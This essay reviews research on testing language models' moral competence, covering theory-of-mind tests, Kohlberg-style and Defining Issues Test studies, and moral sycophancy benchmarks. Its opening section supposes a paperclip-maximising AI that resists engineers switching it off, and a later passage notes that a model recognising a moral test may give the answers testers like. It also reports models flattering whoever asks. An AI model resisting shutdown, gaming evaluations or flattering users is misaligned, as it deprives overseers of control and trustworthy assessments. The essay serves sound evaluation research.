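A machine that could work out everyone's position better than any human being might still treat people badly. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than the best human minds. He thinks it could answer moral questions better than people do, so far as reasoning and evidence can answer them. But its motives would depend on the goals its designers gave it. His example is a superintelligence whose overriding goal is to make paperclips, and which converts the earth into factories for them.

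Bostrom later called this the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he claimed that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal (one pursued for its own sake). By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. For example, improving a chess program's moves does not make it evaluate whether it should play chess.

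If the thesis is true, perspective-taking, like other skills, can serve any goal. The paperclip maker would need to know which engineers might switch it off, what they believed about it and what would reassure them. It would have a reason to become very good at understanding people, so it might pass every false-belief task. Its high score would reflect how useful the skill was to it and would not be evidence of what it wanted.

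The studies of psychopathic traits suggest that perspective-taking skill and concern for others are loosely connected in people, but they offer limited guidance on Bostrom's claim, which is about which minds are possible. The connection could come from human upbringing or human brains, and a machine need not have it.

The rationalist reply is that a fully rational mind would not keep such a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* notes that the argument for danger from superintelligence conflicts with a Kantian tradition in which greater rationality brings a better understanding of morality and a better ability to act on it. Alan Gewirth gave one of the most explicit arguments of this kind in 1978:

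1. Anyone who acts for a purpose must regard her own freedom and well-being as necessary, since she cannot pursue any purpose without them.
2. She must therefore hold that others ought not to take them from her.
3. Her only ground for this is that she is an agent with purposes.
4. Everybody else who acts for purposes has the same ground, so she must accept that she ought not to take their freedom and well-being either.

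The last step is Hare's universalizability, which few philosophers would attack. The weak point is the move from the first step to the second. The paperclip maker needs electricity, and it will try to stop people from cutting off the supply. But this does not mean it must think they *ought* to leave the supply alone. It can treat them like bad weather, as an obstacle that there is no point complaining about. An agent that never makes moral claims on others is not being inconsistent when it denies theirs.

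Bostrom also has a reply that does not depend on refuting Kant. Even if, as the rationalists hold, real rationality includes caring about what is right, a machine could lack rationality in that sense and still be excellent at prediction and planning.

Another argument is that intelligent beings cooperate because they benefit from it. Goertzel and Pitt attribute this view to Mark Waser, who drew on evolution and human history and thought friendly AI was close to inevitable. The argument is good for agents of similar power who will meet again, but much weaker when one side no longer needs the other. Goertzel and Pitt also cite Hugo de Garis, who held the opposite view and pointed to how humans exploit less intelligent creatures.

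The orthogonality thesis is that a brilliant mind with terrible goals is possible, not that such minds are likely. Developers train language models on human writing and then reward considerate answers, which may well produce considerate behaviour in most situations. Researchers have to examine particular systems to find out whether it has, because Bostrom's and Kant's arguments cannot settle this in advance.

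### The *Nature* roadmap

In 2026 Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* on how to find out whether a language model is morally competent. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, explains the paper with help from co-author Joshua May, a philosopher.

Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the morally relevant considerations. Suppose a chatbot rightly tells Ines to apologise. If it would have told anyone in any quarrel to apologise, it has performed well on this occasion without being competent.

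The distinction matters because people already like what these systems write. According to May, recent studies found that many people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of other people, and even to that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* reports a similar preference but suggests that the task may have been too simple, since half of the acts were plain cases of harming someone. May objects to calling such systems moral experts when nobody has a test for expertise. He and his co-authors think competence would be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well, and one would want that evidence before letting it help allocate organs for transplant.

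In Lind's Moral Competence Test, "moral competence" instead means the ability to recognise a good argument on either side of a dilemma. *Evaluating ChatGPT’s moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* gave Lind's test to a chatbot, which had to rate 12 statements about each of two dilemmas, one involving a doctor and one involving workers who break the law. In Haas and colleagues' terms, a good result would still be evidence of performance, because the model might have learned from its training text how people usually rate such statements.

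That is the first difficulty Haas and colleagues discuss, and it affects all the standard moral dilemmas. Psychologists also designed those dilemmas to reveal human biases, and a machine may have different ones. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions whose expected answers are hard to guess. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who is also his child's half-brother, which could happen if a man donated sperm so that his infertile son could raise a child. Nobody has committed incest, but the family relations sound like it, so a model that merely matched the case to familiar writing could wrongly condemn the family.

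Models are also brittle: small changes in a question can greatly change the answer. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. They propose presenting each scenario to a model in many wordings and formats. People are inconsistent too, so it would be unfair to require perfect stability. But someone who condemned a theft in conversation and approved of it on a form would not seem to have a firm view of it.

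A competent model also has to tell which details matter. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but usually not when one is planning her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues suggest writing scenarios with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and others not, to see which replacements change the model's answer. This is their most useful proposal because it directly tests for competence as they define it.

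It also depends on people agreeing beforehand about what is relevant, and they don't always. The fact that Daniel is Ines's older brother might settle who should apologise in one family and be irrelevant in another. Haas and colleagues call this the problem of pluralism, and they don't think a clever test can solve it. They suggest that the world may need an international effort to develop tests for different cultures. A tester could begin with details that nearly everybody treats the same way, such as the day of the week, but that would leave out many of the disputes in which people most want advice.

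May does not think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be. The roadmap describes evidence that would change his mind, none of which requires a machine to have feelings or a childhood. Véliz would presumably say the roadmap therefore tests for something less than moral understanding.

### What a valid test for a machine would need

A test should leave the machine to work out which facts matter morally. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticize most tests for using short scenarios that already point out those facts. For example, a story that says Ines "took Daniel's bicycle while he was unaware" has picked out the one thing a good judge would have had to notice. When Kilov and colleagues put the important facts among irrelevant ones and used less loaded language, several models that had done well on ordinary scenarios did worse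 than people. A better version of the bicycle story would be a month of messages between the housemates about rent, milk and trains, with the position of the kitchen table mentioned once.

The tester also has to score more than the verdict, as Kohlberg did. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveys 69 evaluations and recommends judging the quality and consistency of a model's reasoning on unfiltered information. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how one might do this on a large scale. Experts wrote over 23,000 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, stating what good reasoning should include or avoid. But a long answer can meet many of these criteria just by mentioning everything, and the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its verdict.

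Replaceable details can help with that. Suppose a tester varies four facts in the story of the housemates:

- whether one can see the kitchen table from the hall
- whether Daniel had agreed in the past that silence means yes
- the colour of the bicycle
- the day of the week

Each of the four facts has two options, so there are 16 versions. For any one fact, these form eight pairs that differ only in that fact. The tester asks how much Ines is to blame, on a scale from 0 to 10, and calculates the average difference within the pairs for each fact. A model that always answered 2 would score 0 on all four facts. A model that picked whole numbers at random would average about 3.6 on all four, even if it wrote at length about Daniel's feelings. A model would show the pattern that Haas and colleagues call competence only if its answers changed with the table and the agreement, and hardly at all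 with the colour and the day.

A machine should also be able to ask questions. Kilov and colleagues count noticing missing information as part of moral competence, and Young thought that people should ask others about their lives instead of imagining them. If the messages never reveal whether Daniel needed the bicycle, the best reply may be to ask him. If a test requires an immediate verdict, that reply would count as a failure. So would a question about someone the story barely mentions, such as the father waiting at the birthday lunch.

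None of this would show what the machine will do when it has a goal of its own. A system that recognises a moral test can give the answers testers like, as a job applicant can. The tester therefore also needs evidence gathered while the system is doing ordinary work and nothing suggests that anyone is grading its morals.

Ideally, researchers would compare the scores with an independent measure of how good the system is overall. *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness* (Sun and Schwitzgebel, 2025) discusses what building such a measure would take even for humans, whose actions and motives are far more familiar. For a machine, choosing a narrow outcome in advance is more realistic. For example, if an AI assistant schedules meetings for an office, researchers could check whether the versions that score well on written quarrels also stop giving every inconvenient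 hour to the colleague who never complains.

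## Mind-reading tests and Kohlberg's dilemmas given to language models

Researchers have mostly tested language models with questions that psychologists wrote for people, such as where Sally will look for her ball and whether Heinz should steal the drug. Both stories were probably in the models' training data, so researchers disagree about what a right answer proves.

### The transparent bag

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave false-belief stories to several OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 answered 93% of them correctly, which *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) equates with a nine-year-old's level. Kosinski argued that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning to predict language.

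Tomer Ullman replied by making small changes to the stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside it. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that Sam would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model made the same prediction, even though Sam could now see the popcorn. A model that had understood the first story should not have made this mistake.

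The version of Kosinski's study published in 2024 used 40 new tasks and much stricter scoring. Each task combined a false-belief story with three similar stories in which the character was not mistaken, plus a reversed version of each of the four. To pass a task, a model had to get all eight right. GPT-3.5 passed 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 passed 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do. The change in scoring explains why a survey can place GPT-3.5 at the level of a nine-year-old and the more capable GPT-4 at that of a six- or seven-year-old.

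*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes later research that traced many of the failures on Ullman's stories to poor knowledge of the physical world. The models could represent a mistaken belief, but they did not infer that someone holding a transparent bag can see what is in it. This is a fair defence of their theory of mind, but anyone who doesn't realise that the kitchen table is out of sight from the hall will still misjudge Daniel, however well they understand beliefs in general.

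Also in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on most of them but poorly at recognizing faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realizing it. For example, a visitor tells her friend that the curtains are horrible, unaware that the friend has just bought them. When asked whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story did not give enough information to tell. It answered correctly when the researchers asked whether she more likely knew or did not know.

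Llama 2 did better than people on the original faux pas questions, but further tests suggested that this was because it tended to say that the speaker did not know, whatever the story. GPT-4 understood more than its low score showed.

More recent models have nearly solved the simplest tests. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 (at three levels of reasoning effort) for the curse of knowledge, the tendency to let one's own knowledge affect one's guesses about what others think. The models had to estimate how likely a character was to look for an object in each of several containers.

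GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the place where the character had left the object and 0% to the place where it really was. GPT-4o gave the original location only 43% when the story did not say where the object had gone, but about 77% when it did. Neither the curse of knowledge nor an understanding of the character's position explains this increase, because the extra information should have lowered that probability in the first case and left it unchanged in the second.

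GPT-5's results show that such stories are now too easy to reveal much about the best models. They are not evidence that GPT-5 can predict what people will really do, because an estimate of 100% is too high for a real person, who might forget where she left something or check every container.

Researchers still disagree about whether any of this amounts to theory of mind, according to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026). The paper cites a study by Trott and colleagues of 41 openly available models from five families. Larger models were more sensitive to what a character would know, but patterns in language did not fully account for how people responded to the same stories. People may therefore rely on something that cannot be learned from text alone.

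### Stating a belief and using it

To settle the housemates' quarrel, a model has to recognise that Daniel never saw the note and take that into account when judging what he did next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the ability to state someone's beliefs literal theory of mind and the ability to act accordingly functional theory of mind. It reports that the most capable models match people on many literal tests, though small changes in format can disrupt their performance, and that a model that states someone's beliefs correctly does not always act accordingly.

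A test called SimpleToM measures the gap between inferring what a character knows and using that to predict or judge her behaviour. In one story, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a shop and walks to the till, unaware that the crisps are mouldy. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, predict what she will do next, and judge whether she behaved reasonably when she paid. The test's designers gave it to models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the results as showing that models may grasp what a character knows but often fail to predict her behaviour or judge it correctly.

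In Killen's cupcake experiment, children who had failed the belief question were more likely to misjudge the helper. But a model can pass the belief question about Mary and still blame her for buying mouldy crisps, so passing a false-belief test is weaker evidence of good moral judgment in a model than in a child.

Telling a model what people believe does not always help either. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), GPT-4o-mini ran a simulated scene and had to choose an action in response to what a speaker said. It was told the characters' beliefs but did not use them to interpret the speaker's words. A model with this problem might be told that Daniel never saw the note and still interpret his "Thanks for asking me" as gratitude. GPT-4o-mini is a small model, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

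*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would give someone else a particular belief. The differences it reports between models imply these success rates on its false-belief tasks:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% |

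All but the two Haiku models had some success, and GPT-5 was far ahead. Using knowledge of others' beliefs to decide what to do, a skill that swindlers also need, is evidently harder than answering questions about Sally's beliefs.

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it tracks different viewpoints. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment with two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, in which simple detectors could identify from the models' internal activity both what was true in a story and what the protagonist believed. The evidence suggests that the models used this information in their answers. Their representation of the truth was fairly stable, but even irrelevant changes in wording disturbed their representation of the protagonist's belief. A model like this could lose track of Daniel's viewpoint if his story were worded differently.

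### Why the doctor reported her colleague

Models can also reach the same moral judgment as people while attributing different motives to the person they are judging. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) uses a story in which a hospital doctor, Dr Schmitt, bills an insurer for treatments that never took place, and a colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. In different versions, Dr Bauer does nothing or tells the hospital, a regulator or a national newspaper.

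Earlier researchers had asked two groups, one of 125 people and one of 742, to rate Dr Bauer's character and motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher asked DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-120b the same questions. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were when Dr Bauer reported the fraud than when Dr Bauer kept quiet. The human figures come from the smaller group.

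| | Good character | Wanted to help others | Wanted to harm a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

People and models agreed that a doctor who reports fraud has a better character than one who doesn't. But people did not think reporting showed a greater wish to help others, and they suspected some hostility towards Dr Schmitt. Every model saw more kindness in the act, and most saw little or no extra hostility. In four of the five models, hostile motives were also less strongly related to the rating of Dr Bauer's character than they were for people.

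The models are not necessarily wrong, because nobody can check the motives of a fictional doctor, and people may be too cynical about whistleblowers. Still, a model whose answers rarely account for hostility could give poor advice in a real dispute, where one party may be using a rule to hurt the other. The study used one story, and Wu and Dreher did not register their analyses in advance. The models also gave the top rating so often that some of the differences may reflect how they use a scale. But scale use would not easily explain why every model's helpfulness ratings rose while people's stayed the same.

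### Ranking reasons on the Defining Issues Test

Researchers used Rest's Defining Issues Test to study how respondents judge whose claim should win, which theory-of-mind tests don't measure. Respondents rank a set of considerations, and the P score measures how much weight they give to the post-conventional ones.

*Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4, PaLM-2 and Llama2-Chat. It used five of Rest's dilemmas and four new ones that could not have been in the models' training data. In one of the new dilemmas, a teacher called Rajesh can rent a room in a vegetarian neighbourhood if he keeps his meat-eating secret. The study gave each model every dilemma 48 times with the options in different orders, because models may favour an option because of its position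 in the list.

GPT-4 had the highest score, 55.68, which is in the range for graduate students. Most of the other models scored about as well as college students or average adults. GPT-3 scored 29.84 and often chose the items in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, regardless of their content.

GPT-3's score shows why these comparisons with people need care. Three or four of the 12 items in each dilemma are post-conventional, so someone who ranked the items at random would earn 2.5 or 3.33 of the 10 points on average. Tanmay and colleagues calculate an overall random score of 30.56. Senior high school pupils, who have usually thought about the dilemmas, score about 30, but a model can get the same score without reading them.

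The comparison with graduate students also depends on which dilemmas are included. All the models did badly on a dilemma about whether to report an escaped prisoner who has lived an exemplary life for years. Without that dilemma, GPT-4's average rises to 58.81 and the December 2022 version of ChatGPT reaches 56.44, which would place it at graduate-student level too. GPT-4 also did poorly on Rajesh's dilemma. Tanmay and colleagues advise against taking the numbers at face value.

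Scores also vary with the language of the test. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat on the dilemmas in English and up to five other languages. GPT-4's scores were the most stable across languages. ChatGPT did no better in Hindi than a random ranking, and the models generally did worse in Hindi and Swahili than in languages with more training text. People also judge some dilemmas differently in a foreign language, but it would be very unusual for a fluent bilingual to reason like a graduate student in English and at random in Hindi.

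Newer models do not always score higher. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 35 in English and 29 in Chinese. The older GPT-4 had scored 55.68 and 49.44. Han and Chua (2026), in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, gave a revised version of the test ten times each to Claude 4, Claude 4.1, ChatGPT 4o and ChatGPT 5. Claude 4 and ChatGPT 5 showed more post-conventional reasoning than the other two, so Claude 4.1 did worse than the model it updated. Ten runs of one chatbot show only how consistently that system answers, so they are not equivalent to testing ten people.

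These results would be surprising if the P score measured a general moral capacity that grows with intelligence. They would be less surprising if the score partly measured how developers had taught a model to talk about values, or how well the model handled a list of 12 items.

### Thirteen models and Heinz

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, had models answer in their own words, which is closer to Kohlberg's interview. They tested 13 models:

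- Qwen3-235B (Thinking), Qwen3-80B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B Coder
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku
- DeepSeek V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1
- GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B
- Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B
- Ministral 8B

The six dilemmas were the Heinz dilemma, the trolley problem, and four others about an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. Kasat and colleagues asked the models for a plain answer, step-by-step reasoning, or an answer in the role of a moral philosopher. They collected more than 600 responses and had another language model assign each one to a stage.

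| Stage | Models' responses | Typical human share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 together account for 86% of the responses. Asking the models to answer as a moral philosopher made little difference, with an average stage of 5.61 compared with 5.20 for a plain answer. Model size mattered only slightly, and the smallest model, Ministral 8B, still averaged 5.17. Every dilemma averaged at least 5.28.

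Kasat and colleagues also compared each model's justification with its choice. The two were fairly closely related overall, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation). But some models gave a Stage 5 or 6 justification for a choice that the researchers considered typical of Stage 3 or 4. The researchers call this "moral decoupling" and found it most often in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B.

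One hypothesis is that language models practise moral ventriloquism, meaning that training on people's ratings has taught them to speak as morally mature people do, without the reasoning that such speech normally expresses. Raters like answers that mention dignity and rights, so a model learns to produce such answers whenever it is given a dilemma. Haas and colleagues would call this good moral performance without moral competence.

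The hypothesis is plausible. Kasat and colleagues carefully separate it from their finding about language and say that proving it would require evidence of what happens inside the models. But several of the results they offer in its support are weaker than they look.

### Whether the stages are real

Kasat and colleagues checked the scoring with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3 as judges. Their average stage scores were almost the same, between 5.35 and 5.47. But the three models had similar training, so they may all score answers too highly for using noble language. Their agreement doesn't rule this out, and no human scorer checked the results.

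The judges also assigned 31% of the responses to Stage 6, which Kohlberg had stopped scoring separately. Much of the ranking of the models depends on the distinction between Stages 5 and 6. According to the paper, every answer from Qwen3-32B, the lowest of the 13 models, was at Stage 5 and every answer from Qwen3-235B, the highest, was at Stage 6, so the two would have tied under Kohlberg's later rules.

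The comparison with humans is rough. The percentages in the human column are round estimates, and Kasat and colleagues cite the Moral Machine experiment as a source for their baseline. That experiment asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare. It recorded their choices but not their reasons, so it cannot show how many people reason at each of Kohlberg's stages.

Kasat and colleagues measure the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. One caption gives a range of about 0.20 to 0.76 across the models, which contradicts their report elsewhere that every model exceeded 0.60, with a mean of 0.71. Comparing the two columns of the table above gives about 0.36, though an average over separate models can be higher than the value for the pooled models.

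The headline figure has a similar problem. A chart in the paper shows Stage 4 answers only from Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o, at about 11% each. If the chart is right, Stage 4 would make up less than 2% of all responses (2 × 11% ÷ 13), not 10%, and the share at Stages 5 and 6 would be well above 86%. Either way, the judges placed most answers at the top of the scale, so the main descriptive finding holds, but the exact numbers are unreliable.

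The models' choices varied across the dilemmas. Nearly all the models chose to break the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, and nearly all chose to follow it in the dilemma about the doctor. Kasat and colleagues also argue that a system that gives the same output for different problems is not reasoning about them, but only the stage was the same here. Kohlberg would have expected some consistency in stage, because he thought of a stage as a general way of thinking that a person brings to many different problems.

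The evidence for decoupling depends on the idea that some choices belong to higher stages than others. In their analysis of individual models, Kasat and colleagues treat breaking the rule as the principled choice. But in Kohlberg's theory, people at any stage may choose either option. Someone might argue that Heinz must not steal because every person's rights deserve respect, and this analysis would count her as inconsistent.

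A model is incoherent if it argues that life matters more than property and then concludes that Heinz should let his wife die to protect the druggist's property. To find such cases, a researcher could delete the verdict from each answer, ask people to guess it from the reasons, and see how often they were wrong. Kasat and colleagues instead propose testing models on dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the right action. Either experiment would give better evidence of ventriloquism than Kohlberg's stages do.

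### Whether a machine has to pass through Stage 4

Kasat and colleagues base much of their argument for ventriloquism on how they expect moral reasoning to develop. If models really developed it, they say, small models would reason at lower stages, larger ones at higher stages, and most answers would resemble those of human adults at Stage 4. The models show neither pattern, so their mature moral language seems borrowed.

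A language model is trained on simple and advanced moral ideas together, so there is no reason to expect it to repeat the human order of moral development, or to treat a small model as an earlier stage of a large one. Studying a model's development would require testing the same model repeatedly during its training, which Kasat and colleagues did not do.

They offer Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model with less training on moral questions, as a partial check. They report that it used a poorer moral vocabulary and had lower stage scores. The vocabulary result supports their view. But in their own table, the coding model's average stage is 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general model of similar size.

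Comparing two studies of DeepSeek-R1 gives better support for their suspicion. When R1 answered in its own words, Kasat and colleagues' judges placed it at Stage 5.33 on average. On the Defining Issues Test, it scored 35, not far above random. A person who wrote like a mature moral thinker should easily pick out the principled items, but R1 had trouble doing so. The judges may have been too generous, or R1 may be bad at ranking lists, but its fluent moral prose evidently did not guarantee that it would prioritize principled considerations when it had to choose.

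Moral ventriloquism therefore remains a reasonable hypothesis with little direct evidence. The case against using Kohlberg's stages to measure language models is stronger, because if nearly every model scores near the top, the score can't distinguish a good model from one that has only learned how good answers sound.

### Finding the facts that matter

Every dilemma discussed so far identifies the moral problem for the model. The story of Heinz mentions the dying wife, the price of the drug and the theft, and leaves out irrelevant details. Kilov and colleagues tested how much this helps Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

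In the first experiment, the models and ordinary people answered questions about 12 published scenarios. They listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers but were not asked for their own verdict. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Nine professional philosophers also answered, and 586 people compared the answers in pairs.

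Kilov and colleagues report the results as a coefficient, β, for each model. The estimated chance that a rater prefers the model's answer to an ordinary person's is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β), so a coefficient of 0 means an even chance. For the question of who best identified the relevant features, this gives:

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
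| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |

No model beat people at finding the relevant features in the new scenarios, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse at weighing the features. The models did about as well as people at explaining why features mattered and drawing a conclusion. Their main weakness was in finding the relevant features, which most tests provide.

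The differences are modest, however, and the human answers were not typical, because Kilov and colleagues used only the best of several people's answers to each scenario. They did this in both experiments, so it does not explain why the models did worse relative to people on the new scenarios. But those scenarios differed from the old ones in several ways at once. They were unfamiliar and full of irrelevant detail, and GPT-4o had helped to rewrite them, which may have given it an advantage.

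The philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any question. Perhaps studying moral philosophy doesn't help people notice what matters in an everyday dispute. Or the raters may have been unable to recognise a better answer, in which case we can learn less from their preferences between people and models. In a stronger experiment, researchers would plant particular facts in each scenario and count how often each respondent mentioned them.

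Hardly any other research has tested this ability. Of the 69 studies that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 66 used a fixed set of cases. By their assessment, only one required models to pick out the moral details from a raw stream of information, and only three examined whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Almost half asked models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the justification was the real basis for the verdict. Confirming or rejecting moral ventriloquism would require knowing this.

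A tester who asks a moral question about a story alerts the model to a moral issue, even if the story is long and messy. Snoswell and colleagues recommend using records of what AI agents see and do in their ordinary work, without isolating the moment when something important happens. A tester could give a model a year of the housemates' messages and ask it only to work out who owes what for electricity. If the messages showed that Daniel had been paying Ines's share since she lost her job, and that she thought the landlord had reduced the rent, a perceptive model might check with Daniel before sending them both the figures.

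## Whether a language model's verdict survives an exchange of sides

One can test a language model's fairness in judging a quarrel without relying on the reasons it gives. Suppose Ines types her account of the missing bicycle into a chatbot and asks whether she did anything wrong. Daniel types his account into a separate conversation. If the chatbot clears Ines when she asks but blames her when Daniel asks, its verdict depends on who is typing.

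A chatbot's verdict lacks reversibility if the chatbot does not stand by it once the parties trade places. Comparing the verdicts from both sides also gets around the problem of moral ventriloquism, because a noble paragraph about respect does not make up for a verdict that depends on who tells the story.

Researchers have mostly looked for moral sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell the person asking about a conflict that they are not at fault, whichever side they are on.

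### Clearing both parties

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models with conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and readers say whether the writer was in the wrong. They started with 2,000 posts in which readers had sided with the writer. They had GPT-4o pick out the posts in which the other person was clearly in the wrong and retell each story from that person's side, which produced 1,591 pairs of original and retold posts.

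In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had said the daughter knew nothing. In the retelling, the mother asks whether she was wrong to call her daughter young and stupid. Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared the daughter and blamed the mother, while GPT-4o cleared both.

The models had to answer either "at fault" or "not at fault". On average they cleared both parties in 48% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so least often, at 15% each, followed by GPT-5 at 22%. GPT-4o cleared both in 40% of pairs and Llama 3 8B in 68%. The four commercial models averaged 23%, compared with 62% for the seven that anyone can download. Size made little difference, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did no better than the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

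### Apps and programming interfaces

Cheng and colleagues reached most of these models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software send text to a model. Most people use a company's website or app, which may add hidden instructions, safety filters or a memory of earlier conversations. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave 1,000 of the ELEPHANT pairs to four newer models both ways. The table shows how often each model cleared both parties.

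| Model | Through the API | In the consumer version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Klem and Peters submitted every pair to the consumer versions three times and got the same result each time for 91% of the pairs. The gaps also remained when they set the API's randomness to its minimum for the three models that allowed it.

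Klem and Peters suggest that companies instruct their consumer products to be warm, which may make the models more agreeable. This is plausible for Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, but the study could not isolate the cause. For DeepSeek, they suggest that Chinese culture's emphasis on social harmony may encourage consistent judgments. I doubt this, because the same Chinese company provides both versions and only one was fairly consistent. A difference in how DeepSeek sets up its website seems a more likely explanation.

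The two studies show little sign of steady progress. Through the API, ChatGPT-5.3 did about as well as GPT-5 had, Gemini did slightly better than its predecessor, and Claude and DeepSeek did worse. The comparison is rough because some of the newer models are not direct replacements for the older ones.

### Leniency and siding with the asker

A high score does not prove that a model is flattering anyone. Suppose a model clears any narrator 70% of the time, and its answer to one version of a story is independent of its answer to the other. It would clear both parties in 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7), almost exactly the average Cheng and colleagues found. It would blame both in 9% and only one in 42%.

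This model might just be lenient, and go equally easy on Ines when Daniel asks about her. A model that sides with the asker would be harsher on her in Daniel's conversation. Here are two invented models that the paired test cannot tell apart:

| | Clears Ines when she asks | Clears Ines when Daniel asks | Clears both askers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient model | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Model that sides with the asker | 70% | 20% | 49% |

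A researcher has to ask about the same person in both conversations to tell the two models apart. The lenient model's verdict on Ines doesn't depend on who asks, while the other model clears her 50 percentage points more often when she asks.

The score also doesn't measure how well a model tells right from wrong. A model that cleared 95% of the wronged parties and 50% of the wrongdoers would clear both in about 48% of pairs (0.95 × 0.5). It would be too easy on wrongdoers, but its verdicts would be far better than those of a model that cleared both groups at the same rate.

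DeepSeek's API result looks like extreme leniency. The model cleared both parties in 82.3% of pairs, so it must have cleared at least 82.3% of the wrongdoers. If its two answers were independent and it treated both sides alike, it cleared about 91% of all narrators (the square root of 0.823). It may just have tended to choose the same label.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o was not just being lenient. Cheng and colleagues used it to select the stories, so it had already judged every wrongdoer to be clearly in the wrong. When the wrongdoers told their own stories, it cleared them as well as the other party in 40% of pairs, so its verdict on the same people had evidently changed. However, its instructions were different the first time, and the retelling may have changed the facts. Some of the change would also appear by chance, because the researchers kept only the stories in which GPT-4o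 had first condemned the wrongdoer.

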